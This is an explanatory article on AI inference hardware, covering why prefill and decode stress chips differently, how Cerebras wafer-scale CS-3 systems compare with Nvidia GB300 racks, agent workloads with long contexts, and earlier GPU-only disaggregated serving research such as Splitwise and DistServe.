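# The Cerebras–Nvidia collaboration on inference for AI agents

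## How a language model answers a request

On 1 December 2026 Cerebras and Nvidia, two chip companies that had been competitors, announced a multiyear collaboration on inference, the running of trained AI models to answer requests. In the design Nvidia described in its press release, Nvidia GB300 NVL72 racks process the prompt, Cerebras CS-3 systems generate the output, and Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the two. The companies say this split makes output very fast and yields more of it per megawatt. They are aiming it at AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps and call tools between steps.

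The reason for dividing one request between two kinds of machine lies in how a language model produces an answer.

### From prompt to last token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model is a stack of layers, each containing many numbers, called weights or parameters, that stay fixed after training. To run the model, a computer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through the layers, multiplying it by the weights in each. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

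Each layer also has a step called attention, which adds information from earlier tokens to the current one. For every token, the layer computes two more lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key determines how much weight the token gets when the layer processes a later token, and the value is the information passed on. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the machine stores them for reuse in the KV cache.

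The model first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the machine can process all its tokens in parallel. Prefill produces a KV cache for the prompt and, as *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) notes, the first token of the output. Attention relates every token to all the earlier ones, so the work of attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, according to *SweetSpot* (2026).

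The second stage, decode, produces the rest of the output. The machine can't generate the tokens of a single answer in parallel, because each token depends on the one before. It runs the latest token through all the layers, adds that token's key and value to the cache, picks the next token and starts again. A 500-token answer takes 499 such passes after prefill.

Every pass reads the model's weights, which have a fixed size, and the KV cache, which grows with each token (Stratechery, *The Inference Shift*, 2026, a newsletter article on the chip market). Some newer models slow this growth. In Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters, 69 of the 93 layers keep a small state of fixed size instead of keys and values for every token (Chieng, *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, 2026).

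### Computing speed and memory bandwidth

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Whether the fetching or the calculating takes longer depends on two ratios, which *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) defines as follows. The arithmetic intensity of a computation is

I = F / B,

the number of operations F divided by the number of bytes B that the processor must load. The machine balance of a processor is

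R = P / W,

its peak operations per second P divided by its peak memory bandwidth W in bytes per second. If I is smaller than R, memory bandwidth sets the pace and the arithmetic units wait. If I is larger, computing speed sets it.

The GB300 racks use the Blackwell Ultra GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models). Nvidia lists it at 15 petaFLOPS, or 15 quadrillion operations per second, on 4-bit numbers. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, delivers 8 terabytes per second. The machine balance is therefore 1,875 operations per byte.

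Decode for a single user performs far fewer operations per byte than a GPU needs to reach its peak computing speed. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, then isn't needed again until the next token. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the intensity is about 4 operations per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives one to two, which is consistent with weights stored at 16 or 8 bits. At 4 operations per byte, the GPU would use about 0.2% of its peak computing speed.

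In prefill, the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token in the prompt. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 4,000 operations per byte, more than twice the machine balance. The two are equal at about 470 tokens. This calculation leaves out attention and assumes that every token uses the same weights, but the two stages differ so much that these simplifications hardly matter.

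The bandwidth also limits decode speed. Many large models have several times more parameters than they use for any one token, and the ones they use are called active parameters. At 4 bits each, 40 billion active parameters occupy about 20 GB. A GPU that reads 8 TB per second takes 2.5 milliseconds to read them, so a single user cannot get more than about 400 tokens per second from it, however fast it computes. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives an older example, a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits on Nvidia's A100. The chip's computing speed would allow on the order of 10,000 tokens per second, but its bandwidth limits it to about 145.

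Even 400 is optimistic, because it leaves out the KV cache. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the fuller lower bound for the time per token:

t = (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) / memory bandwidth.

If the user's cache had grown to 10 GB, the ceiling in the example would drop to about 267 tokens per second.

One way around the limit is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, so that one pass over the weights can yield more than one token. Another is to split the model across many GPUs, which read their shares of the weights at the same time. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia's research division, modelled this second approach for Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. It calculated a maximum of 86 tokens per second for one user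 on 8 chips and 776 on 128 chips. Speed rises only about ninefold with sixteen times as many chips because the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer.

### Serving many users at once

A GPU that ran at 0.2% of its computing speed would be a poor investment, so operators use batching, in which the GPU decodes for many users in the same pass. It reads each weight once and applies it to every user's current token. However, each user has a separate cache, and the GPU must read all of them.

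The table continues the example of the 40-billion-parameter model on one GPU. It assumes that each user's cache takes up 1 GB, that all users share the same weights, and that only reading takes time.

| Users in the batch | Data read per pass | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 GB | 381 | 381 |
| 8 | 28 GB | 286 | 2,286 |
| 32 | 52 GB | 154 | 4,923 |
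| 128 | 148 GB | 54 | 6,919 |
| 256 | 276 GB | 29 | 7,420 |

Going from one user to eight multiplies total throughput by six and reduces each user's speed by a quarter. As more users are added, their caches come to make up most of the data read from memory, so sharing the weight reads saves little. Between 128 and 256 users, total throughput rises by 7% while each user's speed nearly halves. Memory is also running out at that point, as Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB. For models that use only part of their weights per token, throughput grows more slowly with added users because different users' tokens need different parts of the weights.

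The trade-off also exists on Cerebras hardware. Chieng writes that processing requests in smaller groups makes each request faster, while larger groups raise total throughput. The memory set aside for KV caches limits how many requests a system can handle at once, according to Chieng.

### Three measures of performance

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first output token. Prefill is one part of it. *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, also includes network transmission, authentication and time in the queue. It notes that under heavy load the queue may account for most of the wait.

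Tokens per second per user is the speed at which one user or agent receives output once output begins. Nvidia defines the full latency of a request as time to first token plus generation time, which depends on this speed. With a 2-second wait and a speed of 100 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes about 7 seconds. Benchmarking tools differ on whether they include the initial wait when calculating speed, so published speeds may not be comparable.

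Throughput per megawatt is the number of tokens per second that a system serves to all users combined, divided by the electric power it draws. It matters to operators whose power supply is fixed. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) presents it as the way to get more capacity from a limited power budget. For a provider that sells tokens, it approximates revenue per unit of power. It does not measure how fast any single user is served. In one benchmark run that Nvidia published, a single GPU produced about 11,077 tokens per second in total and about 117 per user, counting the initial wait.

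A larger batch can raise a system's throughput per megawatt while slowing each user's output. Suppose the GPU in the table, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 2 kilowatts at any batch size. Moving from 8 users to 128 raises throughput from about 1.1 million to 3.5 million tokens per second per megawatt, but cuts each user's speed from 286 to 54 tokens per second. When user speed is high, a small reduction in it can bring a much larger gain in throughput. For Llama 3 70B with short contexts, Davies and colleagues calculated that reducing user speed by about 10% improved throughput per watt nearly thirtyfold.

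Time to first token conflicts with the other two measures when prefill and decode share a machine. If the machine processes a long prompt as soon as it arrives, the new user waits less, but answers already under way stall. Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) compares this to a cook who leaves plates half-finished whenever a large order comes in. Delaying the prompt keeps those answers running but makes the new user wait longer. A performance claim for an inference system therefore means little without the values of the other measures at the same setting. Nvidia's *understanding time to first token metric* recommends plotting response speed against the number of simultaneous requests, as a curve of the best combinations a system can reach.

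### How an agent's requests differ from a chat

In a chat, a person writes a message, reads the reply and writes again. An agent sends most prompts to the model without waiting for a person. The model outputs a request for a tool, such as a command that runs a program's tests, and the tool's result becomes the model's next input. For *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) recorded members of their lab using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the median, tool results triggered 20 times as many model calls as users' messages did.

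*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger record of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Each user instruction led to 8.8 model calls on average. A minority of very long tasks pulls that average up, and half of all instructions needed no more than two tool calls. The sessions cover only coding and come from the researchers' own daily work, so other kinds of agent may behave differently.

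An agent's calls to the model run one after another, so their delays add up over a task. Cerebras promises that its systems will make agents more responsive, but Stratechery considers fast inference for coding a temporary need. It argues that nobody is waiting for an agent that works overnight, so the agent could run on slower, cheaper memory.

The prompts differ even more than the number of calls. With each call, the model receives the whole session history again: instructions, tool descriptions, opened files, its own earlier output and, at the end, the latest tool result. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the median call had about 119,000 tokens of earlier history, 875 new tokens and 214 tokens of output. Processing the full prompt afresh for so little output would be extremely wasteful, so serving systems keep the KV cache from the previous call and run prefill only on the new tokens.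 This is called prefix reuse, or prefix caching. The cache can be reused only up to the first token where the new prompt differs from the old one, because each key and value depends on all the tokens before it.

Sessions can also share a prefix, for instance when several agents have the same tool descriptions and work on the same code. *Bridging LLM Serving and CXL-SSDs with Chunk-Aware KV Cache Management* (2026) simulated 48 coding sessions in five groups with large shared prefixes. The shared parts were used so often that they stayed in fast memory, while parts used by only one session could be pushed out.

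In the TraceLab sessions, 95.7% of all input tokens came from a cache. The misses occurred mostly after a user had paused to read or think. Some caches were gone after a pause of more than five minutes, and nearly all were gone after an hour. Because of these misses, the machines ran prefill on 5.3 times as many tokens as were actually new. Keeping the caches longer would avoid much of this extra work, but it takes memory. At the providers' list prices, a cached token costs about a tenth as much as a fresh input token, yet reading cached history made up 59.5% of the sessions' cost and output only 11.2%.

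Prefix reuse avoids most of the prefill but doesn't reduce the work of decode, where each new token still requires reading the keys and values of the entire history. Long histories also leave room for fewer users in a batch, which removes much of the benefit of batching. For Llama 3 70B on 128 chips, Davies and colleagues calculated a maximum total of 822,000 tokens per second when each user has a context of 4,000 tokens, and 26,000 when each has 128,000, which is close to the median in the coding sessions. Each user receives about 42 tokens per second in both cases.

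## Two rival machines: GPU racks and whole-wafer processors, 2015 to 2025

A GPU's memory bandwidth is low compared with its computing speed, partly because most of its memory sits on separate chips beside the processor. SRAM, which is built into the processor, is far faster, but a chip of ordinary size has room for very little of it, so Cerebras made an enormous chip to fit more.

### One processor from a whole wafer

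Chipmakers print many copies of a processor on a round silicon wafer and then cut them apart. Andrew Feldman, Gary Lauterbach, Michael James, Sean Lie and Jean-Philippe Fricker founded Cerebras in 2015 to make a single processor from a whole wafer. Cerebras says it was unclear at the time whether this was technically possible. The January 2020 IEEE Spectrum article *Cerebras’s Giant Chip Will Smash Deep Learning’s Speed Barrier* gives the founders' reasoning. Neural networks move large amounts of data and need memory close to the processor cores. Data travels fastest, and with the least energy, within a single piece of silicon, so the piece should be as large as possible.

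Earlier attempts had failed, most famously at Trilogy Systems, the company of the mainframe designer Gene Amdahl. The larger a chip is, the more likely it is to contain a manufacturing defect, and Trilogy had no way of coping with defects. Cerebras filled its wafer with hundreds of thousands of small, identical cores, so that it could include spares and route data around the faulty ones. Spare cores and links took up only 1.5% of the first wafer's area (AIwire, 2019). The current wafer, the WSE-3, has 970,000 cores and uses 900,000 of them, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026). The upper layers of wiring are also made with masks, or stencils, customized for each batch of wafers so that the wires bypass that batch's defects. The extra masks are expensive, but nearly every wafer ends up usable.

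The cores also had to communicate across the whole wafer. Chipmaking machines expose one rectangle at a time, so the wafer is a grid of 84 identical rectangles, 12 by 7. On an ordinary wafer, the strips between the rectangles stay blank because a saw cuts along them to separate the chips. Cerebras and its manufacturer, TSMC, spent more than two years developing a way to run wires across these strips.

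Lauterbach told IEEE Spectrum that supplying power was harder than cooling the wafer or coping with defects. The first wafer needed 20,000 amperes, and current entering at the edge would have lost its voltage long before reaching the middle. The current therefore enters from above, through a million copper posts. Silicon, copper and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, which would have broken the connections. Cerebras' engineers spent a year and a half inventing a material that could absorb the difference.

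Cerebras presented its first whole-wafer processor in August 2019. Fortune (2019) described it as apparently the first wafer-sized chip to reach the market as a viable product, after decades of attempts by other companies.

### From training machines to fast inference

At first Cerebras sold its systems for training. Eclipse, an early investor, recalls that in 2016 Cerebras pitched a giant chip that would train AI in days, at a fraction of the cost of GPU clusters. Early customers of the first system, the CS-1, included Argonne National Laboratory. Outsiders had little basis for comparing the CS-1 with GPUs, because Cerebras published no results on MLPerf, the industry's shared benchmark, and preferred to let customers try the machine on their own data.

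Sales were slow, and Cerebras' founders acknowledged in their letter in the May 2026 share prospectus that the first two generations "struggled to find a home". When Cerebras introduced the WSE-3 in March 2024, it still described the chip as "purpose built for training" the largest models (Cerebras, 2024).

The way the wafer was used for training does not suit decode. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes how the weights stay in an external memory unit and stream onto the wafer one layer at a time. During training, each weight serves a large batch of tokens, so slow delivery does little harm. Decode needs the weights again for every new token. The CS-3's external connection carries 150 GB per second, so streaming a 140 GB model would take almost a second per token. Fast inference therefore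 requires keeping all the weights in SRAM.

Cerebras launched an inference service in August 2024, using its existing WSE-3 processor. Cerebras (2024) reported 1,800 tokens per second on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and 450 on the 70-billion-parameter version, which it spread over four wafers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured nearly the same speeds, according to insideHPC's *Cerebras Claims Fastest AI Inference* (2024).

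Cerebras attributed the result to memory bandwidth. At 16 bits per weight, the larger model occupies 140 GB, so generating 1,000 tokens per second would require 140 TB per second of bandwidth, about 42 times what Nvidia's H100 GPU delivers. Cerebras also said that connecting more GPUs would not speed up individual answers, but the calculations by Davies and colleagues show that this was an overstatement.

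Several startups were competing on speed by then. A Groq chatbot produced 500 tokens per second in February 2024, SambaNova reached 1,000 in May, and Cerebras exceeded 2,000 in the autumn (Fortune, 2024). Groq's chips, like Cerebras' wafer, keep the weights in SRAM.

Cerebras measured itself mainly against Nvidia. It advertised its new service as 20 times faster than clouds running on Nvidia GPUs. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that eight Blackwell GPUs had generated 1,000 tokens per second per user on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. A week later Cerebras issued a press release titled "Cerebras Beats NVIDIA Blackwell", which cited Artificial Analysis measurements of 2,522 tokens per second for Cerebras and 1,038 for Nvidia. The lead had fallen from 20 times to 2.4 times, probably in large part because the comparison had changed. Commercial clouds batch many users together,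 while Nvidia's demonstration was meant to show how fast a single user's output could be.

The press also treated the two companies as rivals. In February 2026 OpenAI released a small coding model that ran on Cerebras wafers. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* noted that it was OpenAI's first GPT model not to run on Nvidia hardware.

The 2024 records were set on models that are small by today's standards, and VentureBeat notes that Cerebras's chips were long perceived as able to handle only small and mid-sized models. Cerebras has since served larger models that still run fast. In May 2026 Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model that Cerebras serves with speculative decoding. Cerebras (2026) reports that this is 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest GPU cloud and 23 times that of the median provider.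 OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, which is up to 14 times the speed of OpenAI's standard service. These ratios imply roughly 40 to 150 tokens per second for the slower services.

### The hardware of the GB300 NVL72 and the CS-3

Nvidia's specification covers a whole rack, while Cerebras' covers one system, which contains one wafer and takes up less than half a rack. The table lists the two separately.

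| | One Blackwell Ultra GPU | GB300 NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | One CS-3 system (one wafer) | Rack of two CS-3 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights and KV cache | 278 GB of HBM | 20 TB of HBM | 44 GB of SRAM | 88 GB of SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 42,000 TB/s |
| Power | 1.4 kW | about 135 kW | up to 27 kW | 55 kW |

The 278 GB is the usable part of the GPU's 288 GB, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Nvidia's product page lists no power figure for the rack. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) uses the 135 kW figure for Lenovo's version, which can peak at 155 kW, and ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72* reports 132 to 140 kW for Supermicro's. For the CS-3, an older Cerebras specification gives a peak of 23 kW. The datasheet that Voltgrid News cites gives 27 kW per system and an average of 47 kW for a two-system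 rack running inference.

Cerebras claims in its prospectus that its wafer has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200, which has the same 8 TB/s as the Blackwell Ultra. That figure is correct, but the wafer draws up to 27 kW and the GPU package draws a small fraction of that. One wafer has 36 times the bandwidth of a full GB300 rack. Per kilowatt, the CS-3 has about 180 times the rack's bandwidth and about one-ninetieth of its memory.

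The difference in capacity comes from the memory technology. SRAM takes up processor space that cores could use, and it costs far more per bit than HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips. SRAM fills half of the WSE-3's area but holds only slightly more data than one 36 GB HBM stack. A Blackwell Ultra GPU has eight of these stacks.

Better manufacturing will not add much memory to a wafer. The first wafer had 18 GB of SRAM, the second 40 GB and the third 44 GB. Xie and colleagues point out that SRAM cells don't shrink in the most common version of TSMC's next process, so a future wafer could gain memory only by giving up cores. The CS-4, announced in August 2026, runs the third wafer's design at twice the clock speed and still has 44 GB per wafer.

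Computing speed is harder to compare. Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOPS for the WSE-3. According to Xie and colleagues, this assumes that seven out of eight numbers are zeros that the cores can skip. Without that assumption, their figure is 15.6 petaFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, close to the 15 petaFLOPS of a single Blackwell Ultra GPU on 4-bit numbers. The comparison favors the GPU because lower-precision arithmetic is faster, but they argue that most large-scale inference is moving to 4 bits.

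Kundu and colleagues found that a rack of two CS-3 systems had 2.15 times the 16-bit computing speed per watt of a rack of B200 GPUs, but this result depends on the assumption about zeros. They used 250 petaFLOPS for the CS-3 rack and 108 for the GPU rack. Nvidia's figure is also based on an assumption about zeros, but only that one value in two is zero. Without either assumption, the figures drop to about 31 and 54 petaFLOPS, and the GPU rack has the higher speed per watt.

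The CS-3 is therefore slow for the power it uses during prefill, which is limited by computing speed. The GB300 rack has about 14 times the CS-3's computing speed per kilowatt, though this again compares the rack's 4-bit speed with the CS-3's 16-bit speed.

The wafer is also poorly connected to the outside. Each GPU in the rack can send 900 GB per second to the others over Nvidia's NVLink connections, six times the 150 GB per second of an entire CS-3. Xie and colleagues trace this to the manufacturing method. All 84 rectangles must be identical for the wires between them to line up, so any circuit for external connections has to appear in every rectangle, including those in the middle of the wafer, where it would be useless.

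### Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

A large model's weights don't fit in 44 GB, so Cerebras has to divide the model among many wafers. Chieng works out how many wafers the open model Kimi K3 needs. Her example uses the CS-4's wafer, but the CS-3's has the same amount of memory, so the count applies to both.

With 3 trillion parameters at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, the weights take up

3 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 TB.

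Divided equally among 93 layers, that is about 16 GB per layer. The 69 layers with a fixed-size state need almost no room for a cache, so two of them fit on a wafer, which makes 35 wafers. The other 24 are full-attention layers, which store keys and values for every token of every request. Each of these gets a wafer to itself:

35 + 24 = 59 wafers.

A full-attention wafer then has 44 − 16 = 28 GB left for the KV cache. Chieng rounds the parameter count up; *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the widely used inference program vLLM, gives 2.8 trillion. At that count, a layer would take up about 15 GB. Three layers still wouldn't fit on one wafer, so the total remains 59.

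The wafers work as a pipeline. The first runs its layers on the current token and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the second, which runs the next layers, and so on until the last wafer produces the next token. The weights never move, and the activations are small enough to send over the slow external connection. Cerebras serves GPT-5.6 Sol the same way. Xie and colleagues consider a pipeline the only practical arrangement for these wafers, because splitting a layer across several of them would require exchanging far more data.

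A single request would leave 58 of the 59 wafers idle at any moment, since its next token cannot start until the current one is finished. The system therefore works on many requests at once, each at a different stage of the pipeline. Each stage can also process a small group of requests together, called a micro-batch. The number of requests under way is then

number of stages × requests per micro-batch.

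In this simplified version, with one stage per wafer, keeping the pipeline full takes at least 59 requests. Cerebras uses more, smaller stages in production, so the real number is higher.

The KV cache limits how many requests can be under way. Each one needs space on all 24 full-attention wafers, because each of those wafers stores the keys and values for its own layer. If a layer stores b bytes per token and a request is T tokens long, the maximum is

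28 GB / (b × T).

Chieng assumes an average request of 256,000 tokens. If, as an illustration, a layer stores 1,000 bytes per token, each request takes up 256 MB per wafer, and about 109 requests fit. At 2,000 bytes per token, only 54 would fit, which is too few to fill even the simplified pipeline, so at any moment some wafers would be idle.

With a smaller model, spreading the layers over more wafers frees cache space. K3's full-attention layers already have a wafer each, so adding wafers won't free more space for them unless Cerebras splits a layer or its cache. Caches can be moved on and off the wafer, but slowly. Each CS-3 comes with a server holding 6 TB of ordinary memory for caches, but transferring 28 GB over the 150 GB/s connection takes almost 0.2 seconds, long enough to generate well over 100 tokens at the speeds Cerebras offers.

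### Why thousands of times the bandwidth gives tens of times the speed

The speeds from August 2024 show how little of the wafer's bandwidth a single user's output requires. Reading the 140 GB of Llama 3.1 70B at 21 PB per second takes about 7 microseconds, but at 450 tokens per second, each token took about 2,200 microseconds. Nearly all of that time must have gone to other things, such as arithmetic, moving data between cores and wafers, and waiting for earlier steps to finish.

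The machine balance of the WSE-3 is 15.6 / 21, or about 0.74 operations per byte, compared with 1,875 for the Blackwell Ultra GPU. Decode for one user needs about 4 operations per byte, so the wafer's memory can deliver weights more than five times as fast as its cores can use them.

In a pipeline, also, only one wafer at a time works on a given user's token, while all 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack can read parts of the same layer simultaneously. For one user, the wafer's 21,000 TB/s should therefore be compared with the rack's total of up to 576 TB/s. This reduces the wafer's advantage from 2,625 times over a single GPU to 36 times over the rack, before any other losses.

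Passing activations from wafer to wafer takes time as well. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, another SemiAnalysis article, put each hop at 5 microseconds on the CS-3. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* gives 2 microseconds for direct links on the CS-4. If K3's tokens make 59 hops, counting the return from the last wafer to the first, the hops alone limit one user to

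1 / (59 × 5 µs) ≈ 3,400 tokens per second

on the CS-3, and to about 8,500 with 2-microsecond hops. These limits assume one token per trip, and speculative decoding can raise them. They would apply even if the wafers calculated instantly, and they become lower as models grow, because larger models need more wafers.

GPUs also fall short of their theoretical speed, because they have to exchange partial results and operators batch many users together. The actual speed difference between the machines depends on how far each falls short.

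Xie and colleagues estimate that the CS-3 generates about 2,000 tokens per second per user on frontier models. For Blackwell GPUs they expect about 100 at reasonable load, and 200 as a theoretical maximum at which nobody operates. On these estimates the CS-3 is 10 to 20 times as fast. Both machines' estimates are open to question. The CS-3 figure is more than twice the 750 tokens per second that OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Nvidia's Maverick demonstration exceeded 1,000 on eight GPUs, though with a smaller model. Artificial Analysis provides firmer evidence. On Kimi K2.6, it measured 981 tokens per second for Cerebras, against about 146 for the fastest GPU cloud. This suggests that the CS-3's advantage is smaller than estimated over a well-tuned GPU service, but still large over a typical provider.

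### The cost of long contexts

Agents worsen the SRAM shortage because they send long histories with every call. In May 2026 Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median length of roughly 96,000 tokens, similar to the median history in the TraceLab sessions. Cerebras had planned its service around an average of 64,000 tokens, and its public service accepted at most 128,000.

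For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, Xie and colleagues estimate that a million-token context requires at least 20 CS-3 systems and that serving 256 requests at once requires about 40. They estimate that such an installation would cost more than $20 million and draw 1 MW. Most of the first 20 systems hold the weights, which would fill 18 wafers at 4 bits per parameter. The next 20 hold more users' caches.

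The 59 wafers for Kimi K3, each in a CS-3 system, would draw up to 1.6 MW. One GB300 rack drawing about 135 kW could hold the same 1.5 TB of weights and leave roughly 18.5 TB for caches, compared with 672 GB on the 24 full-attention wafers, but each user would get much slower output. In a similar comparison for DeepSeek V4, Xie and colleagues calculate that a buyer could get five GB300 racks for the price of 24 CS-3 systems, and conclude that the GPUs would serve far more tokens in total.

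## Separating the two stages on GPUs, 2023 to 2025

GPUs can run both prefill and decode, and until 2023 operators usually ran both on the same machines. This arrangement, called aggregated inference, is simple because one copy of the weights serves both stages and the KV cache is already where decode needs it. But the two stages compete for the same processor. Disaggregated inference began as a way to avoid this competition by running them on separate machines. The first designs used only GPUs and appeared more than two years before Cerebras paired its wafers with other companies' chips.

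### How one prompt delays other users' answers

The simplest way to batch requests is to start a group together and admit no new ones until all of them have finished. Nvidia's older FasterTransformer software worked this way. Answers ran without interruption, but the batch shrank as short answers finished, and new users had to wait for the longest one. Orca, a research system from 2022, and then vLLM let requests join or leave the batch after every pass. They also started on new prompts as soon as memory was free, because a larger batch produces more tokens in each later decode pass.

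The drawback is that a long prompt delays everyone else's answers. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues call this a generation stall in *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024). For Falcon-180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters, they report that prefilling a 4,000-token prompt takes about 1,150 milliseconds and a decode pass for 32 users takes about 200. The timeline below uses these figures to show what happens when user C sends a 4,000-token prompt while users A and B are in the middle of their answers.

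| Time | Work on the GPUs | Users A and B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 ms | Decode pass | One token each | Prompt arrives and waits |
| 200–1,350 ms | Prefill of C's prompt | Nothing | First token at the end |
| 1,350–1,550 ms | Decode pass | One token each | Second token |

A and B wait 1,350 ms for a token that normally takes 200 ms. With a smaller model on two A100 GPUs, Agrawal and colleagues recorded stalls of several seconds in vLLM.

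Orca could process a prompt and ongoing answers in the same pass, but the pass then took as long as the prompt required. Agrawal and colleagues measured a worst case in which such a pass took 28.3 times as long as a decode-only pass.

### Chunked prefill

One remedy is to split the prompt into chunks while keeping both stages on the same GPUs. *SARATHI* (2023) introduced this technique, called chunked prefill, and Agrawal and colleagues developed it into a full scheduler. Each pass has a token budget, the most tokens it can process without exceeding the permitted wait between output tokens. The scheduler first adds one token for each user in decode, then fills the rest with a chunk of a waiting prompt. With a budget of 512 tokens and 32 users in decode, each pass has room for 480 prompt tokens, so a 4,000-token prompt takes nine passes.

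This works because decode leaves most of a GPU's computing capacity idle, and the chunk uses some of it. Without that idle capacity, if C's prompt ran in four chunks, each would add a quarter of the prompt's 1,150 ms to a decode pass, and A and B would receive a token about every 490 ms. C's first token would arrive at about 2,150 ms instead of 1,350, and by then A and B would have as many tokens as without chunking. In practice the passes are shorter, because the GPU reads the weights once for both the chunk and the decode tokens.

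*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) points out, however, that the user with the long prompt gains nothing directly. That user's prefill takes somewhat longer, and other users' tokens arrive a little more slowly while it runs. The benefit comes under load, when fuller passes raise throughput and shorten the queue for everyone.

Agrawal and colleagues measured how many requests per second a system could accept within set latency limits. Their scheduler handled 2.6 times as many as vLLM for Mistral-7B on one A100 and up to 3.7 times as many for Yi-34B on two A100s. For Falcon-180B across eight GPUs, the gain reached 5.6 times.

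Smaller chunks disturb decode less but use the GPU less efficiently. GPUs divide matrices into blocks of fixed size, so prefill can also slow down when the chunk size is not a multiple of the block size. In some cases, prefill took 32% longer with chunks of 257 tokens than with chunks of 256.

Chunking also adds memory traffic. Each chunk needs the keys and values of all the chunks before it, so a prompt cut into N equal chunks causes

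(N − 1) / 2

extra readings of the full cache. For a 32,768-token prompt in chunks of 512, that is 31.5 readings. Agrawal and colleagues found that this does little harm, since computing speed still sets the pace of attention in prefill even when chunks are small. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DistServe*, consider it a real overhead that grows with the length of the context. They also argue that chunking only softens the interference, because a prompt and an answer in the same pass still slow each other down.

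### Splitwise, DistServe and Mooncake

*Splitwise* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving each stage its own machines. One pool of servers runs prefill and sends the KV cache over the cluster's fast network to a second pool, which runs decode. A third, mixed pool helps whichever stage is overloaded.

Their design also let the two pools use different GPUs. Nvidia's H100 has about three times the computing speed of the older A100 but only about 1.6 times its memory bandwidth, so the newer chip speeds up prefill much more than decode. Patel and colleagues compared four combinations: A100s for both stages, H100s for both, H100s for prefill with A100s for decode, and H100s for both with a power limit on the decode machines. The baselines were clusters of A100s or H100s that ran both stages on every machine. Splitting the stages gave up to 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost,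 or 2.35 times the throughput for the same cost and power. These results come from a simulator that used timings measured on real machines.

DistServe, which followed in January 2024, shows more directly how much the interference reduces throughput. Zhong and colleagues served a 13-billion-parameter model on A100s, with 512-token prompts and 64-token answers. They measured how many requests per second each GPU could handle while 90% of requests met limits on both the time to first token and the time per output token. A GPU running both stages handled 1.6, one running only prefill handled 5.6, and one running only decode handled 10. Two prefill GPUs can therefore keep one decode GPU fully supplied, since 2 × 5.6 is more than 10. Together, the three serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU running both stages.

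DistServe finds such combinations automatically by simulating many ways of dividing the model and the GPUs between the stages and picking the one that serves the most requests per GPU. Zhong and colleagues tested it on 32 A100s with OPT, a family of open models from Meta, against vLLM and against DeepSpeed-MII, a system with chunked prefill. The table gives DistServe's request rate as a multiple of each baseline's.

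| Task | Compared with vLLM | Compared with DeepSpeed-MII |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2.0 to 4.6 | 1.6 to 7.4 |
| Code completion | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Summarization | 4.3 | 1.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 7.4 is an outlier. On code completion and summarization, chunked prefill alone closed most of the gap to vLLM, and splitting the stages added 60% to 80%. The prompts were also short by current standards, because OPT accepts at most 2,048 tokens.

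Splitting the stages requires a copy of the weights in each pool, and the cache has to travel between pools. In DistServe's tests, this transfer took less than 0.1% of the total time, but only because the software placed matching parts of the two stages in the same server, where the GPUs have fast NVLink connections. Zhong and colleagues also warn that failures can spread. If one decode machine serves several prefill machines and breaks down, none of them can pass their work on.

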